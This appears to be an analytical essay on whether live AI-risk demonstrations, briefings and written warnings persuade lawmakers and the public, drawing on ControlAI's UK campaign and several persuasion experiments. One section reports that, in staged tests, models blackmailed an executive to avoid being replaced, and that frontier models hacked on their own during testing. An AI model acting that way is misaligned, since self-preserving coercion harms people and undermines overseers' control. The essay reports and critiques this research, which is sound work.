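The same pattern appeared in December, when House Democrats announced plans to investigate AI companies and seek new rules. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they were responding to frontier models that had carried out hacks on their own during testing. The only members NCITE and Politico name at the sessions were Republicans, and Republicans responded to the Democrats by complaining that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The sessions may have helped some members understand the incidents faster, but no one seems to have asked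 them whether they did.

### ControlAI's briefings in the United Kingdom

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has relied mainly on explanation. Its policy advisor Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She asked them to support a statement that acknowledged that AI poses an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three, or at least 23 people, publicly supported it. Early advisers had said that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. She later gave more than 140 briefings, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign.

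García Martínez describes no live demonstration in these meetings. She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority made people doubt it, so she relied mainly on the list of people who had signed a 2023 statement saying the same thing. She showed it to parliamentarians and watched them read the names, which included Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company executives. If they suspected the executives of hype, she pointed to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely. She also brought press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and she recommends a video of under two minutes about research on deceptive models.

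García Martínez's experience is a serious problem for the claim that abstract warnings fail. Almost everything she used was speech or writing, and the danger was more remote than a cloned voice, yet a third of her audience took a public position. This suggests that many warnings lack credibility, which a trusted name can provide without any software. It also suggests that Altman's warnings may have failed partly because they came from him.

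She doesn't reject Hansen's view, though. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and she found such opinions common. She often jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people more "gut-level understanding" of what is coming than any polished pitch. CivAI uses the same phrase on its home page. She thinks concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour help to close the gap, but only partly.

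The British result can't be compared directly with the American ones. ControlAI asked for a signature, which takes much less commitment than sponsoring a law. CivAI says it pitches no specific policies, so it would have no supporters to count even if it had changed lawmakers' minds. García Martínez also had 45 minutes with each parliamentarian and followed up relentlessly, whereas visitors to NCITE's September event could wander between laptops and leave. British parliamentarians have very small staffs, so a free briefing on an unfamiliar subject may be more useful to them. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are also probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email.

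The figures for ControlAI are its own, but some of the results are public. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, using a procedure that lets backbenchers propose laws but rarely produces one. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, in a letter that ControlAI published. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI has got lawmakers to commit themselves in public, which none of the demonstrations clearly did, but like them it has not changed government policy.

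### The objection to staged misbehaviour

Both kinds of campaign sometimes rely on experiments in which researchers give a model an incentive to misbehave. The video García Martínez recommended is about one such experiment, and MAIA's deception exhibit drew on another. CivAI presents a third to the public, in which models use blackmail to avoid shutdown.

Anthropic published the best-known version of the blackmail test in June 2025, as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave models a goal and access to the email of an invented company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

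Critics object that the researchers contrived the scenario by supplying the threat, the secret and the deadline, and by leaving the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on a lot of fiction may just be recognising this sort of story and continuing it. Someone who sees only the blackmail email could easily conclude that office chatbots blackmail people, but Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

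*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues, more broadly criticizes research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time read a great deal into striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Later analysis found that another chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been imitating his trainers. The paper argues that researchers studying scheming risk repeating these mistakes by attributing human motives too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory of what they are testing. It calls for more rigorous experiments and does not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

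Anthropic's researchers had conceded part of this in their own report, writing that real deployments would offer a model more options and that putting so many important facts close together might have made the scenario feel artificial. They defended such tests as a way to find failures before they do harm, much as engineers crash cars on purpose. The team ran the blackmail test many times on 16 models, so the result was more than an anecdote. In a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was being tested (7%). This counts against the idea that it was only playing along, although a model's statements about its situation are not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour.

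Both sides are right about different conclusions. The staged scenario is enough to show that several leading models would choose blackmail in some circumstances without anyone asking them to, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. A presenter can teach the audience something true by explaining how the researchers set up the scenario, but showing only the email is misleading. That explanation is hard to fit into a two-minute video.

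### From present misuse to loss of control

Most of the demonstrations for politicians have been about misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. ControlAI's main concern is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Seeing a demonstration of misuse may give an audience some limited help in judging the risk of loss of control. A lawmaker who thinks chatbots are good only for recipes will probably dismiss any warning about more powerful systems, and a convincing demonstration of misuse can show that lawmaker that AI can already do more than that.

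But a jailbroken model does what the user types, so it offers no evidence about whether a model would ever pursue an aim that nobody gave it. In a comment beneath the online version of the post, García Martínez, writing as leticiagarcia (2025), says that some parliamentarians assume an engineer must have programmed an AI system's behaviour. She replies that developers grow these systems from data and do not write their behaviour line by line. Watching a model follow orders gives people little reason to doubt the parliamentarians' assumption and may even reinforce it. They may then decide that policing bad users is enough.

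The blackmail test addresses the question more directly because nobody told the models to threaten the executive. The hacks that models carried out during testing in 2026 also address it more directly, with the advantage that no researcher had to invent a victim.

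## Experiments on vivid, personal and first-hand warnings

None of these campaigns randomly assigned people to a demonstration or a briefing, so their results mix the effect of the format with the effect of who chose to come. A randomised experiment avoids this because its groups should start out alike, and a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the message.

No one appears to have published such an experiment on demonstrations of AI risk. A direct test would randomly assign some people to a live demonstration, such as a deepfake of themselves or a session with a jailbroken model, and others to a good briefing on the same facts. The available evidence comes from experiments on related subjects, each of which tests only part of CivAI's argument.

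### The closest trials

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps people write a story about their own lives after a future event. The user answers questions about their circumstances, the software writes an opening based on the answers, and a language model suggests the next few words whenever the user pauses. The exercise is personalised and hands-on, although the user is working with a story rather than a dangerous system.

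The team ran one experiment on cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. Some participants wrote about the event for six or seven minutes. Others read an expert's story about it, or used the software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing about the event made the issue feel closer to people's own lives by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A shift of 0.36 means the average person who wrote about the event felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the story.

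Opinions about policy moved less reliably. The advantage over the expert's story was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and the difference between people who wrote about science funding and people who wrote about something irrelevant could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that many people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. Many people have probably made up their minds about AI in general by now, too, but fewer may have done so about a narrower subject such as jailbroken models, which Representative Bacon had not heard of before NCITE's event.

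Some participants said they had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. A legislator watching a deepfake of himself could easily do the same, and leave thinking about his reputation instead of the law. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted, and their design can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of writing.

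Another experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), did isolate personalisation. It gave American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or a letter in the voice of their own child in 2050, using the child's name, age and location. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

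The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had read all of their material. That left 659 in the report group and 480 in the group with the child's letter, so parents seem to have dropped out at different rates, which may have made the groups less alike. Any parent can also dismiss a letter from 2050 as invented, whereas a cloned voice proves that the cloning works. The result is evidence against the idea that a personal message is enough to change political views, but it is weak evidence about the effect of personalised proof.

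### Vividness

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether vivid information is more persuasive. Information is vivid if it is concrete, emotionally striking and close to the person receiving it. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and judged the effect of vividness on persuasion to be "weak if existent at all".

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) reported more positive results. This meta-analysis combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages were more persuasive than dull ones by 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. When the researchers removed the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. An advantage of 0.17 would raise agreement with a proposal from 50% to about 57%, a useful but modest gain.

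The advantage for attitudes was also smaller when the topic was negative. This may matter less to CivAI than it seems. Blondé and Girandola suggest it happens because vivid detail strengthens whatever feeling a subject already provokes. If so, a vivid warning could make people more hostile to AI without making them like the proposed remedy any more.

They also describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, even though the vivid messages had not changed their attitudes any more. This is a good reason to be wary of the praise from officials who called demonstrations a "wake-up call" or "irreplaceable", since the officials may have been sincerely reporting how persuasive a demonstration felt. In another experiment, a concrete recorded editorial persuaded people less than an abstract one, and the researchers argued that the vivid material had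 distracted listeners from the main point.

Most of the 43 experiments used students as subjects, and the experiments generally varied the pictures, wording or personal stories in advertisements and health messages. Live demonstrations could work better than these averages suggest because, unlike a photograph in a leaflet, they also offer proof.

### Fear and what people can do about it

Many demonstrations are also fear appeals, messages that try to change people's attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people, mostly from research on health. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the team found no conditions under which they backfired.

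In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Pictures and videos also did no better than text. The average effect was 0.36 for text and 0.20 for pictures and videos, a gap that chance could explain. If these results apply to AI, CivAI gains little by making a demonstration more alarming once the audience is worried.

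Efficacy statements, which assure people that they can take the recommended step or that it will work, made a clearer difference. Messages with one had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. One common explanation is that frightened people tend to deal with the danger if they see a workable remedy, but if they see none, they may deal with their fear instead by denying the threat or no longer thinking about it.

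*Threatening communication*, a meta-analysis, supports a stronger version of this idea. It covered only the six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those studies, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues found some effect even without efficacy statements, but they averaged behaviour together with attitudes and intentions, and attitudes are usually easier to change.

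A presenter demonstrating deepfake fraud can tell the audience to hang up and call back on a number they already know. A remedy is harder to offer after the biological demonstration, because a legislator can't do much about a jailbroken model except support some policy, and CivAI says it doesn't pitch specific ones. This leaves the audience free to choose but may make the demonstration much less effective. A presenter could recover some of the effect without lobbying by describing several possible measures, with the evidence for and against each.

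The same meta-analysis gives some support to the claim about threats to oneself. Messages that stressed both the seriousness of a danger and the recipient's own risk had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed only seriousness. These figures come from different studies, though, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect measures how far messages moved people towards the advice, whether or not their picture of the risk became more accurate.

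### Phishing exercises and digital literacy

Employers have tested personal warnings on a larger scale than CivAI could. Many send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Like a deepfake of the viewer, the exercise shows people that they themselves are vulnerable, and it does so at the moment they make the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups received either a fixed page of advice or an interactive lesson, each of which was either general or based on the email that had just fooled them. On average, the trained groups' click rate was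 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a much larger difference, since one about vacation policy fooled about 31% of the control group, compared with fewer than 2% for one about an Outlook password.

Tailoring the lesson to the employee's own mistake made no consistent difference. Few people paid attention to any version. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. The trial's best evidence for hands-on teaching is that employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish. But employees weren't randomly assigned to finish, so the lesson may have helped, or more careful people may have been likelier to finish it.

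Ho and colleagues also review a trial in which trained employees did no better than those who only got an email warning about the consequences of failing again, which suggests that the training worked mainly as a reminder. In other trials they review, people scored higher on security quizzes just after a course but lost the gain within four or five months. If the effect of an AI demonstration fades as quickly, a legislator who sees one in January may remember little of it by a vote in June.

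An audience at a briefing pays more attention than a nurse closing a web page between patients, so the trial probably understates what a good demonstration can teach. Clicking on a link is also quick and habitual, whereas a legislator judges a policy over weeks, with advice from staff and lobbyists. The phishing results are most relevant to Hansen's hope that ordinary people will learn to suspect a fake, and they give little reason to expect that one encounter will change habits for long.

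Other training has done better, and without using a cloned voice or a jailbroken model. Stanford Impact Labs' *Empowering Diverse Digital Citizens* reports field studies in which short videos significantly improved older adults' digital literacy skills, at a median cost of $0.22 per person. Older adults may have had more to learn than hospital employees, whose employer already required annual security training. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants, chosen at random, saw a warning before they talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views, and the warning helped protect them.

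Using AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried about it. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compared students who used AI in two courses with a control group. Concern that AI reduces contact between people changed little in either group. The courses weren't meant to reveal a danger, so this is weak evidence about CivAI's demonstrations, but it suggests that how well a hands-on session works depends on what the presenter asks people to try.

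### Written and spoken warnings about AI

Several experiments have tested the abstract warnings that CivAI considers inadequate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three largest, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

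In two of the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried people more. Reading a few sentences of text therefore shifted beliefs slightly, though the experiments compared it only with no message.

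Longer texts can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found no substantial effect. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people in that group's final sample shifted their views substantially. All of them had passed a reading test, so they had read more closely than most people read a warning in the news.

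A talk may also persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk, debate and question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

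This audience had chosen to come and was already worried, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Because nobody knows the true probability, the survey can't show whether the audience became better informed or only more alarmed. Still, newcomers' answers changed most, as in the As-If Machine experiments, which suggests that any format will achieve more with a legislator who is new to AI than with one who has followed it for years.

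These results fit ControlAI's success with explanation and make it hard to argue that abstract warnings don't work. CivAI could still be right that demonstrations work better. But almost any message can work better than none, so a fair test has to compare demonstrations with a good briefing.

### A trial with three arms

A decisive trial would randomly assign participants to hear a briefing, watch a demonstration, or operate a demonstration that used their own voice or data. The same presenter should give all three groups the same facts, amount of time and advice about what to do.

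Three months later, the researchers would ask everyone a yes-or-no question, such as whether they support mandatory outside testing of advanced models. They should also ask factual questions, including some whose correct answer is reassuring, to check whether people have become better informed.

Suppose that 50% of the briefing group would say yes, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% in another arm. The number of people needed in each arm is:

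n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two formats were equally good, the researchers would wrongly report a difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The 0.25 and 0.24 measure how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person in each arm, and more variation makes an effect harder to detect. The 0.01 is the square of the ten-point difference, so smaller effects require much larger samples. If demonstrations beat briefings by only the seven points that the lower vividness estimate implies, each arm would need about 800 people.

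Detecting even the ten-point difference would take 1,155 people across three arms. CivAI had given its biological demonstration about two dozen times in Washington. Split across three arms, that is about eight offices each, enough by the same formula to reliably detect only a jump from 50% to 100%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula is unreliable for such small groups. Counting every staffer separately wouldn't solve the problem, since people in one office talk to each other and work for the same boss.

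Congress has only 535 voting members, too few for a trial with one participant per office. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, but persuading enough of them to accept random assignment would be difficult. A trial with the public is much more practical. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per arm, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for a single experiment. CivAI's Deepfake Sandbox already runs online, so researchers could use it at little cost.

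The third arm would differ from the second in two ways. Its participants would operate the system, and they would see themselves in it. If that arm did best, the researchers could not tell which difference had helped. To find out, they would need another 385 participants for a fourth arm, in which people operate a demonstration that imitates somebody else.
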